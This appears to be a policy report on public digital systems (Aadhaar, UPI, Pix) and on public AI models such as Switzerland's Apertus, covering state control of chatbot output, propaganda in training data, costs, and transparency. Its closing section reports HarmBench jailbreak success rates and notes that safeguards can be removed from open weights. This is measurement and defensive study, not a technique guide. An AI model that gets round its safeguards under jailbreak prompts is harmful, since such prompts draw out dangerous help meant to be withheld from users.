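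Parliament then passed a law in 2016 that let the government require Aadhaar for benefits and let private companies use it to check identities. In 2017, the government made the number compulsory for income tax returns and told people to link it to their bank accounts and mobile phones.

On September 26, 2018, the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar law by four votes to one but restricted how Aadhaar could be used. The government could still require an Aadhaar number for welfare benefits and taxes, but not for bank accounts, mobile phones or school admissions. Private companies lost their broad right to use the system. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole law.

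Some of these limits did not last. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed. Rules issued in January 2025 allowed businesses in fields such as travel, health care and online shopping to apply for permission to use it. Customers are supposed to be able to choose a different document, but someone who urgently needs a phone may not want to argue with the shop about it.

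Cost explains much of the spread. ICLE cites a survey that found Aadhaar cut the cost of checking a new customer's identity from about $12 to $0.06. At that price, almost every office and business has a reason to want the check, so function creep can happen without any plan to control people. It can still do serious harm, as the loss of food rations in Jharkhand showed.

Some uses look more deliberate. ICLE reports allegations that one state government used Aadhaar to "clean up" voter rolls and that a political party misused it in another state. If true, this is more alarming than banks' use of Aadhaar, because people wrongly removed from the rolls lose their vote. Insiders can also abuse the system, as when a bank manager in the state of Bihar used Aadhaar records to open fake accounts in customers' names and defraud the government.

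### What UPI payments reveal

UPI creates a different risk, because payment records can reveal things people never told the government. A monthly donation to a mosque suggests a religion, and regular payments to a cancer clinic suggest an illness. *Ten Years of UPI*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that small, frequent payments create more detailed profiles than traditional bank records do. The connections between UPI and Aadhaar make it easier to link a person's payments to other information, although the two systems do not automatically feed a single database.

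India passed its first comprehensive data protection law in 2023. Organizations must delete personal data once they have used it for its stated purpose, or when the person withdraws consent. People can ask to see their data. But the law has broad exemptions for the government, and critics say these let officials obtain data from intermediaries without consent. The law has no exemption for journalists. CSIS says that India's central bank only recently issued advice on a standard way to erase payment data, so the right to erasure may have little practical effect yet.

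India also requires payment data to stay on servers in the country. This makes the data harder for foreign governments to reach, but does not protect Indians from their own government.

CSIS writes more about what the government could do than what it has done, and documents no case of mass surveillance through UPI. Visa and Mastercard also know a lot about their customers. The main difference is scale, since NPCI's switch handles more than four-fifths of India's digital payments by number.

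### American pressure over Pix

The clearest case of an outside power trying to change a public system involves Pix, Brazil's public payment system. In July 2025, on President Trump's orders, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose unreasonable or discriminatory policies burden American commerce. Pix is only one part of the investigation, which covers six subjects, including ethanol, deforestation and court orders against social media companies. But the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thinks it may be the first Section 301 case to target a country's domestic payment system.

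USTR (2026) ruled on June 1, 2026 that Brazil had unfairly disadvantaged American payment companies, partly through policies that favored its "national champion". According to the Atlantic Council, the office objected to four features of Pix:

- Large financial institutions have to offer it.
- Banking apps have to display it prominently.
- Individuals use it for free.
- Businesses pay capped fees.

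USTR also objected to the central bank's dual role as regulator and operator. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that USTR made no finding, for now, on Brazil's restrictions on sending personal data abroad, which had been another American complaint.

Card companies have a commercial interest in the case. Visa and Mastercard had objected to Pix for years, according to Payment Expert (2026). Musat, citing the Financial Times, reports that Marcelo Tangioni, Mastercard's president in Brazil, complained that the central bank was competing with companies it supervised. This doesn't show that the card companies asked for tariffs, or that their complaint is wrong. ICLE makes much the same argument about the central bank's two roles.

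The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) argues that Pix is open to foreign companies on equal terms. Google Pay had been the largest of Pix's payment initiators, the companies that let people start payments from outside their bank's own app, and Visa also had permission to operate in the system. Most participants joined voluntarily, and the United States has its own public payment system, FedNow.

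This is a good answer to the charge that Brazil shuts out Americans, but a weaker one to the charge that it favors Pix, because a rule can treat every nationality equally and still make private companies promote a state-run competitor. The comparison with FedNow helps Brazil's case only a little, because American banks can refuse to join FedNow, and FedNow has to charge enough to cover its costs. Brazil acknowledges that the two systems differ.

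The banks that have to offer Pix support it. The president of their association, Febraban, said it "makes no sense" to see anticompetitive problems in Pix, according to bne IntelliNews' *Brazil banks defend Pix against US claims* (2026). The central bank that runs Pix also supervises these banks, so they have a reason to avoid criticizing it. But if Pix were badly hurting them, their association would probably have made some public complaints.

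### Tariffs on sugar and aircraft

On July 15, 2026, USTR (2026) announced a 25 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, which took effect a week later. The United States may lower the tariff if Brazil reduces the burden on American commerce, or raise it if Brazil retaliates, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

An American official told Reuters that the aim was to stop Pix from getting "special treatment" because the government owns it, not to abolish it, according to PYMNTS's *Brazil Signals Surging Confidence in Plan to Export Pix Globally*. Ending that treatment could mean anything from moving Pix out of the central bank to letting banks stop offering it.

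On November 25, the United States proposed a new duty on some sugar and a further 10 percent tariff on finished aircraft, which USTR's *Fact Sheet* had listed as exempt in July. Jamieson Greer, the head of USTR, said the measures were meant to "help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). The sugar duty would be between $0.44 and $0.60 per kilogram, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026), which is more than the world market price of raw sugar, about $0.40 per kilogram at the time.

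Brazil's government responded that the proposed U.S. tariffs were meant to force changes to Pix and other domestic rules, and that it would not yield to threats. It is still willing to negotiate but has not ruled out retaliation. The public can comment until December 30, and Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the hearing date.

So far, this outside attempt to control Pix has not worked. President Lula has repeatedly promised not to change Pix, and the central bank does not appear to be retreating either. In August it said it was assessing links between Pix and similar systems abroad, according to Reuters reporter Ayres. But the dispute is costing sugar mills and aircraft makers money, or soon will, and they have no say in how Pix works. If the tariffs last, these companies may become a domestic lobby for changing it.

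Private networks are also exposed to foreign governments. When the United States imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, Visa and Mastercard complied, and millions of Russians temporarily lost access to their card accounts. *Digital Sovereignty and Payments* reports that the two companies then controlled more than 90 percent of Russia's credit card market. Russia responded by creating its own card network. A government can give orders to a company based in its territory, but it has to bargain with another government over a public system like Pix. Public ownership made Pix a more obvious political target but also made it harder to switch off from abroad.

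### China's rules for chatbots

China has gone furthest in controlling the output of AI models, mostly without owning them. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those of private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state or divide the country. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

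A technical standard published in February 2024 turns these principles into tests. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering risks from political subversion to discrimination. When people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The developer also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. In a third set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

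Without the last requirement, a cautious company might teach its chatbot to avoid politics entirely. To pass, the chatbot has to answer some political questions in ways officials find acceptable.

### How much the models' answers differ

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their responses tended to be shorter and less accurate.

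Chinese models also held back more than foreign models when the researchers asked in English, and the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. Both results suggest that the difference doesn't come only from training on Chinese text, much of it already censored, and that developers deliberately limited the answers, as one would expect from the rules. The study cannot separate the law's effect from companies' own caution, and newer models have since replaced most of those it tested.

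In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The center belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, so its choice of narratives warrants some skepticism. But it tested copies of the models on its own computers, so the bias was in the models themselves and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website. People who download these models to escape American control may therefore still be subject to some control by Beijing.

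### Influence through training data

A state can influence even models it has no legal power over. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how Chinese state media gets into models' answers. They found large amounts of it in public collections of Chinese text that developers use for training. Commercial models had also memorized distinctive propaganda phrases at higher rates than phrases from other documents.

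The researchers tested whether this text changes a model's answers by giving an open-weight model extra training on state media. The model then answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favorably. They also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more favorable to the government. The extra-training experiment is the stronger evidence, because the language comparison could partly reflect other differences between Chinese and English writing.

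Chinese state media can influence a model without anyone's cooperation, because it is free and plentiful while independent Chinese journalism is often censored or behind a paywall. A developer who collects whatever is available will end up with a lot of propaganda. A public model trained in Europe would have the same problem unless its developers looked for it.

### American conditions on neutrality

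In July 2025, President Trump used the federal government's buying power to set terms for language models. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits federal agencies to models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models do not favor what the order calls ideological dogmas, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into them. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for taking its model out of service. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts.

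These conditions are much milder than China's. They cover only what the government buys, and a company can decline government contracts and keep selling to everyone else. The order also lets suppliers comply by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind a model, without revealing its parameters.

But "neutral" is hard to define, and the order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a supplier can guess which biases the current administration is most likely to complain about. Training separate versions for different customers is expensive, so a company may prefer to adjust the model that everyone uses. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company has done so. A later administration could use the same kind of contract to push in the opposite direction.

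### What ownership adds

China's rules show that a government can control private models quite thoroughly if the law allows it. Private ownership does little to protect people from the government in such a country.

Ownership can give a regulator a motive to misuse the powers it already has, as the WhatsApp case suggests. It also makes interference easier to hide. To change a private model, officials usually have to issue a rule, sign a contract or send an order, and the company may publish it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If a ministry runs its own laboratory, a minister can phone the director and ask for different training data. Outsiders might never find out, especially if the laboratory keeps its data secret.

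But public ownership can bring legal duties that private companies don't have. *Digital Sovereignty and Payments* points out that citizens can go to court to demand equal access to public services. The US Constitution restricts how the government treats people's speech but leaves private companies largely free to decide what their chatbots discuss. In a country with independent courts, a public model might therefore be easier to challenge in court than a private one.

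Courts are slow, however. India's Supreme Court gave its main ruling on Aadhaar eight years after the government issued the first numbers, and by then more than a billion people had enrolled.

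## Whether public bodies can build models people will use

A public model has little effect if nobody uses it. Several governments have paid for models, and the best documented is Switzerland's Apertus, which has been available for more than a year. Some users are satisfied with it, mainly for translation and other well-defined jobs, but it is well behind the models that private companies give away.

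### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it on September 2, 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, and 40 percent of the text was not in English. Apertus is fully open, so anyone can download it and inspect its training data and code.

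Most of the public contribution was time on Alps, the national supercomputer. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, put the final training run at 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) and the whole project at perhaps 10 million. At commercial prices of $6 to $10 an hour, the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million. About 20 researchers worked mainly on the model for six months, and about 80 other people contributed.

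Apertus is clearly publicly built but only weakly publicly governed. Sanders and Schneier found that the project is largely independent of Swiss political institutions and that its scientists want to keep it that way.

The team released version 1.5 on July 24, 2026, after training the existing models further instead of starting again. Apertus can now understand images and audio, take in four times as much text at once, and work through a problem before answering. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the main training runs used about 2 million of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the project.

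Alps also has to serve other scientists. For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another group needed the entire machine, and the team could train Apertus only on nights and weekends. The team also stopped training the larger model before it had gone through all the planned image and audio data, which is partly why it does worse than the smaller model on several image and audio tests.

### How it compares with private models

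Xu and colleagues compared the larger Apertus model with other models that anyone can download. The table shows some of the results, in percent, without the thinking mode. Llama comes from Meta, Gemma from Google and Qwen from Alibaba. OLMo is the fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
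| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

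Apertus 1.5 is a large improvement on version 1.0, but it still trails Llama 3.3 on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison. The two models are the same size, and Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, 19 months before Apertus 1.5. Llama even scores higher on questions about Switzerland. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, not far below Apertus. The private models in the table are not their makers' strongest, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the table shows.

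Openness may partly explain Apertus's weaker performance. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government program that has adapted Apertus, says in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that truly open developers have to do without some data, which hurts performance. But openness can't be the only reason, because OLMo is also fully open and beats Apertus on knowledge, science, mathematics and programming with less than half as many parameters. Apertus's developers spread their training over far more languages and applied unusually strict rules about which websites they could use. OLMo's developers also get computing power from Google and the chipmaker Nvidia.

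The smaller Apertus model does better against its rivals. It follows instructions more reliably than any other model of its size that Xu and colleagues tested, including Qwen's. On 12 tests of other languages and cultures, it typically trails Qwen by about three points, but by more than 13 on three of them.

Apertus is weakest at working as an agent, which businesses increasingly want from AI. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design version 1.5 for this. It can use outside tools, such as a search engine, but not while it is thinking, and the team did not test how well it uses them over several steps.

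### What users found

Weeks after the first release, some users called Apertus "unusable". A year later, Ibrahim reported more than 4 million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 modified versions. The canton of Ticino had decided to use it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits the most. Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds AI systems, often prefers Apertus for translation when documents are sensitive or involve Switzerland's four national languages. CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own computers to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament.

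Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had not used Apertus for any client by September because it thought the model was not ready. But it has run one of the most useful tests. It operates a chatbot that answers questions about the city using official web pages, and it offers one version with an OpenAI model and another with Apertus. Both versions got a new model in July 2026. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) gives automatic ratings of the answers to real users:

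| Model | Period in 2026 | Answers rated | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | January–June | 1,466 | 91.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | January–June | 3,935 | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 | July 25–August 14 | 287 | 87.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 31–August 14 | 216 | 99.1% | 86.6% |

Apertus improved by 19 percentage points on the stricter measure, but OpenAI's model improved by 16, so the gap narrowed only from 30 points to 27. Apertus 1.5 was still behind GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that Liip's chatbot had used in the first half of the year. Luna is also the smallest model in its family.

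Apertus gave fewer acceptable answers than before because it more often responded that it did not have the answer. When asked who the mayor of Zurich was, it responded that its documents did not contain the name, while Luna answered correctly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus, because its version of the chatbot used a weaker search system that often failed to find the right page, and gave the model half as much source text with each question. When Liip put the same 20 questions to both versions, Luna gave the better answer to six and Apertus to two, with 12 ties. Sanders and Schneier had guessed that people might prefer Apertus 1.0's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time. If ties count as half a win, Apertus 1.5 scored 40 percent, though against a much weaker OpenAI model than the one they had in mind.

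Liip gave Apertus less text to save money. Apertus is free to download, but running it through a Swiss hosting company cost about four times as much per token as using Luna. That may be a bigger problem for a public option than the difference in quality, since its purpose is to offer a service at a low price. A ministry with sensitive documents might accept the extra cost, but a small business probably would not.

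Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the Apertus project, says it is "not about competing with frontier models". That is reasonable for a university project, but it gives little support to advocates who expect a public model to hold down private companies' prices.

### Projects elsewhere

Spain's ALIA is the project most similar to Apertus. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA's main model, which has 40 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer and released it in January 2025. The model specializes in Spanish and the country's other official languages. The government's initial investment was €10.1 million, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Pedro Sánchez presenta ALIA, la inteligencia artificial estatal en castellano*. BOE (2026), the official gazette, records an €8.4 million contribution to the center, which may be part of that investment. These sums probably exclude much of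 the supercomputer's cost.

Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) called the ALIA model the most advanced of its kind in Europe. But Sanders and Schneier describe its early reception as rocky, and Spain took another 11 months to release a version trained to follow instructions, which it announced in *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025). The government planned a health project and a chatbot for the tax agency. The Spanish government (2026) said in March that companies and public bodies were already using ALIA, which is much vaguer evidence than the named deployments of Apertus.

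OpenEuroLLM has as much computing power as Apertus but has achieved less with it. This consortium of 20 European institutions has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers, and so far it has released mostly small reference models. Tan and colleagues call the models' quality "unremarkable" beside that of models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, even though one of them receives funding from the project. They say Europe started at a disadvantage because separate projects for French, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and other languages had divided the available computing time so finely that none could have trained a frontier model.

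Britain, South Korea and India are each backing private companies to build a national model. Sitaraman and Parek count this fusion of state and company as one of four approaches to public AI. A company may be better than a university at selling and supporting a product, but the public may pay for a model it does not control. The British model, Lumen Sovereign, has no record of use yet.

Current AI is a non-profit that is more a funder than a developer. The French government gave it €100 million, and its other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the non-profit has commitments of more than $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI describes its goal as a "public option" for AI, but public money is a minority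 of its funding, and it would presumably compete with Google DeepMind's parent company.

| Project | Money or computing | Model | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 6–10 million GPU-hours for version 1.0, worth $36–100 million | 8 and 70 billion parameters | At least 70 deployments |
| ALIA | €10.1 million at first | 40 billion parameters | Companies and public bodies, according to the government |
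| OpenEuroLLM | More than 10 million GPU-hours | Mostly small reference models | Little evidence so far |
| Lumen Sovereign | A share of Britain's £500 million AI program | In development | None yet |
| Current AI | More than $400 million committed | Had just started spending in July 2026 | Too early to judge |

AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch to serve Southeast Asian languages, but Sanders and Schneier report that it now mostly adapts open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. This gives it a better model for less money, but it doesn't know what data those models were trained on. It has also made a version based on Apertus, whose training data it can inspect.

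### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Public AI projects have far smaller budgets than the AI industry. Menlo estimates that the industry spends $102.5 billion a year on model development, about a thousand times the highest estimate for Apertus's computing. If Current AI raises all the money it hopes for, it will have $500 million a year, about half a percent of the industry total. The industry figure covers many companies and failed experiments, so a single frontier model costs much less, but leading developers keep the exact costs secret.

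The public models' lag in time is harder to estimate. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy told Ibrahim that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. Sanders and Schneier compare its test scores to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of late 2022, which would make the gap nearly three years. The best open-weight models, which come mostly from private Chinese companies, are only months behind the frontier. A public laboratory that only wants to build the best model behind the frontier therefore already has strong competition.

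Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, which might seem to solve the problem. Suppose the leading company spends $10 billion on each new model, a public laboratory spends $100 million, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The laboratory can match the leader's current model once that model costs a hundredth as much to build. Because 3 multiplied by itself 4.2 times is about 100, this takes 4.2 years. But by then the leader has had 4.2 more years of progress, and the laboratory is as far behind as it was at the start. In general,

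lag in years = log(leader's budget / follower's budget) / log(yearly fall in cost).

If costs fell tenfold each year instead of threefold, the lag would be log 100 / log 10, or 2 years. Faster progress shortens the lag but doesn't eliminate it as long as the leader has more money. If costs fell threefold each year and the leader doubled its spending every year while the laboratory's stayed the same, the laboratory would fall almost five months further behind each year.

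In practice, developers behind the leaders can shorten a four-year lag by copying published methods or training on a stronger model's answers, which is partly how Chinese companies stay close. The public laboratory's model also keeps improving. A four-year lag is a serious weakness in a model competing to write software, but it matters much less for a job that leading models could already do well four years ago.

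### How many people download public models

Downloads allow only a rough comparison of how much models are used, because one download can serve thousands of people and automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly. The table shows monthly figures that Tan and colleagues collected for several models in January 2026, along with an average for Apertus's first year.

| Model | Developer | Downloads per month |
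|---|---|---|
| CLAP | LAION, a non-profit using public supercomputers | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit | 900,000 |
| Apertus, all versions | Swiss public institutions | About 330,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Allen Institute, a non-profit | 170,000 |

A single version of Llama gets about 18 times as many downloads as Apertus, and developers also build Llama into many other models. OLMo has few downloads even though it beats Apertus on most tests of ability, so performing well for an open model is evidently not enough to attract users. Apertus may have benefited from its languages and the publicity around a national project.

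CLAP, a type of model that matches sounds with written descriptions, is the exception. LAION trained CLAP models with help from public supercomputers, and at release they equaled or beat similar models from the big companies. Public computing can therefore produce very popular models, at least in a specialized field where a non-profit can afford to match the best private work.

### Serving a model costs money too

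Apertus was trained on a public supercomputer, but this did not provide a way to serve it. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that supercomputing centers are not set up for round-the-clock public use. CSCS now offers Apertus as a service, but only to its own users and Swiss academics. Several companies also host the model, and in a test by Xu and colleagues, five of them took 2.1 to 4.3 seconds to answer.

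Everyone else can use the non-profit Public AI Inference Utility, which works much like an ordinary chatbot. A user types a question on its website, and its software sends the question to whichever partner has computers available, which runs the model and returns the answer. The public donors include CSCS, AI Singapore, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Amazon, Intel and the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo have also contributed. Funders include Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

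Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* says that the partners set aside 115,000 GPU-hours for September 2025, roughly as much as a city the size of Geneva uses in a month. Geneva has about 200,000 people and Switzerland about nine million. At the same rate, serving the whole country would take about 5 million GPU-hours a month, so two months of service would use as much computing as the entire development of Apertus 1.0. This estimate is very rough and probably too high, because Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that Amazon's contribution of 24 chips, worth about $124,000 over three months, lasted far longer than the team expected. Still, the estimate suggests that running a successful public model would soon cost more than training it.

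The Utility also shows how hard it is to avoid the big technology companies. After the first donation, Public AI moved much of its work to Intel-backed machines in Amazon's cloud, which have since hosted Spain's ALIA models and the smaller Apertus model. So free access to European public models depends partly on the world's largest cloud provider. Public AI hopes for long-term government support and is also considering advertising and paid subscriptions.

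A model needs regular updates as well. Users of Apertus 1.0 complained that its answers got much worse in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. The developers had not tested for this, so they added a test. Before releasing version 1.5, they had about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organizations try it, and these testers found faults the team had missed.

Universities have little reason to maintain a model for the public. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the work involves many tasks that produce no publications and don't help anyone get tenure. Supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to take on some of these tasks. The Utility does not use people's conversations for training unless they agree, which protects their privacy but gives the developers less to learn from than private companies have.

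### Where a modest model is good enough

Translation is the clearest success for Apertus. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual speakers to score translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model produced each one. From German into Sursilvan, a variety of Switzerland's Romansh language, the smaller Apertus model scored 77. EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 4, and a model from the French company Mistral scored 0. EuroLLM scored higher when translating English into Dutch, 85 to 74. The raters were team members and people they knew, and the comparison included no leading private model.

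The smaller Apertus model also beat Google Translate and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of very difficult translations, but it succeeded in only 12 of 911 attempts (1.32 percent). The larger Apertus model succeeded only six times.

The best evidence on public services comes from Portugal, where a big technology company supplies the chatbot on the government's website. It answers questions about more than 2,300 services, from passports to pensions. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a rival that runs on local computers, which they describe in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*. Their chatbot searches the same official pages and passes the most relevant ones to Gervásio 70B, a model the University of Lisbon adapted for Portuguese.

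They tested both on 146 short questions and on longer, more conversational versions of the same questions, and had another AI model rate the answers from 0 to 5. The local chatbot scored 4.14 on the short questions, compared with 4.02 for the government's, and 3.97 on the long ones, compared with 4.01. This is essentially a tie, although the model that rated the answers is the one Gervásio is based on, which might have favored Gervásio. Size still mattered, since a smaller version with 8 billion parameters scored only 2.84 on the short questions, even with the same search system.

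Much of the performance came from the search system, since Gervásio 70B scored only 3.53 on the short questions without it. A chatbot that can look up the rules for renewing a passport doesn't need to have memorized them or be able to prove theorems.

The local chatbot's weak point was speed. On a machine with ten chips, 100 people using it at once typically had to wait 23 seconds for an answer of about 75 words. With 500 people, the typical wait was a minute. The government could buy more machines, and Branco and colleagues think it could easily afford them, but they do not give a price.

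Gervásio is an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.3, so a private company paid for the expensive part of its training. Portugal's result, like Singapore's recent choices, is therefore better evidence that public bodies can adapt and host a model than that they can train one from scratch. An existing open-weight model is probably enough for a government that needs a translator or a benefits chatbot, as long as companies keep releasing such models.

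## Whether public models change private safety practice

Even a public model with few users could change how private companies behave if it set an example they felt obliged to follow. Switzerland's Apertus is the best test of this, because its developers took unusual care over training data and published what they did. A public model could influence private companies in five ways:

- It could prove that a costly precaution is practical.
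- Governments could require outside audits of any model that receives public money, and private companies might then come under pressure to accept them too.
- Public agencies could refuse to buy models with weaker safeguards than the public one.
- Public and private models could go through the same safety tests, so that outsiders could compare them.
- People who got used to a safer model could demand the same from private companies.

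### What Apertus does differently

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to avoid certain pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text, so a newspaper that objects in 2024 may find its articles from 2015 still in use. According to EPFL's technical report, the Apertus team applied objections retroactively. It looked up the robots.txt files of the largest sites in its data as of January 2025 and deleted text going back to 2013 from sites that blocked AI crawlers. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. If a site's file was unavailable, the team kept the text.

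The team also tried to keep Apertus from memorizing its training text. A model normally learns to predict every token, so it may learn to reproduce a passage that appears many times. The team used a method called Goldfish loss, which does not train the model to predict about 2 percent of the tokens. Whether a token is skipped depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are skipped each time a passage appears.

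To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. When the team later gave Apertus the start of a planted passage, its continuation was usually no closer to the original than it was for books that had not been planted. But Apertus largely reproduced 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These texts appear across the web with different line breaks, which put the gaps in different places.

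Finally, the team published a charter of 11 articles on how the model should behave. Some are distinctly Swiss, such as preferring consensus to winner-take-all decisions, while others are general, such as refusing harmful requests and keeping humans in control. The charter is less unusual than the data practices, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar documents before Apertus existed.

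Apertus shows that the precautions are practical for a model of its quality. A private company could reply that Apertus is well behind the frontier and that the precautions may be one reason. The deleted text was a small share of the total but may have included some of the best writing on the web.

### Did companies follow the example?

The closest thing to a test comes from the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission could not enforce this requirement until August 2, 2026, so for most of the first year companies had a legal duty and a good example in Apertus but could not yet be fined.

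The leading companies did not follow Apertus's example. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major new models without a meaningful summary of their training data. Three months later, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gave Apertus's summary straight A's but still found none from the leading developers. It argued that if small research teams could write one, well-funded companies could too.

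Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 by August 7. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The lab thought another 46 models should have had one.

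But the companies did not match Apertus's standard. The lab gave Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. In August, the lab had complained that no developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for them. It also criticized vague wording, such as a statement that Microsoft "may use" a method to filter out illegal content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model and all later releases in its life cycle, so it may not show what changes between versions.

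Pleias, a private developer, got the best grades, with an A+ on both measures for its latest models, so good disclosure is not unique to public projects. The team behind Apertus, a public model, had trained its filter for toxic text partly on data from Pleias.

This record contains no clear case of a private company copying Apertus. It covers only data summaries, so it could miss a company that adopted retroactive opt-outs or Goldfish loss. Apertus gave critics proof that the companies could comply, which may help regulators reject excuses. But the leading companies published summaries only once they could be fined, and then mostly did the minimum.

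### How safe Apertus is

A public model is unlikely to set a safety standard for private models if it is less safe than they are. The Apertus team tested version 1.0 of its model and other open models on HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like cybercrime and chemical weapons. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model gave harmful help. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

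| Model | Direct requests | Requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.1 | 53.5 |

Apertus did better than the models from Meta and Google, but was much easier to jailbreak than Alibaba's Qwen. The Apertus team did not try to make the model resistant to jailbreaks. They argued that anyone can remove such resistance from a downloaded model, so whoever runs the model should add filters around it.

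LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?* reported that Apertus rejected at most 21.2 percent of attacks on its own, but up to 99 percent with these filters. LatticeFlow AI sells services of this kind, so it had an interest in the result. The filters it tried included products from Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, so a public model might depend on private companies for its safety.

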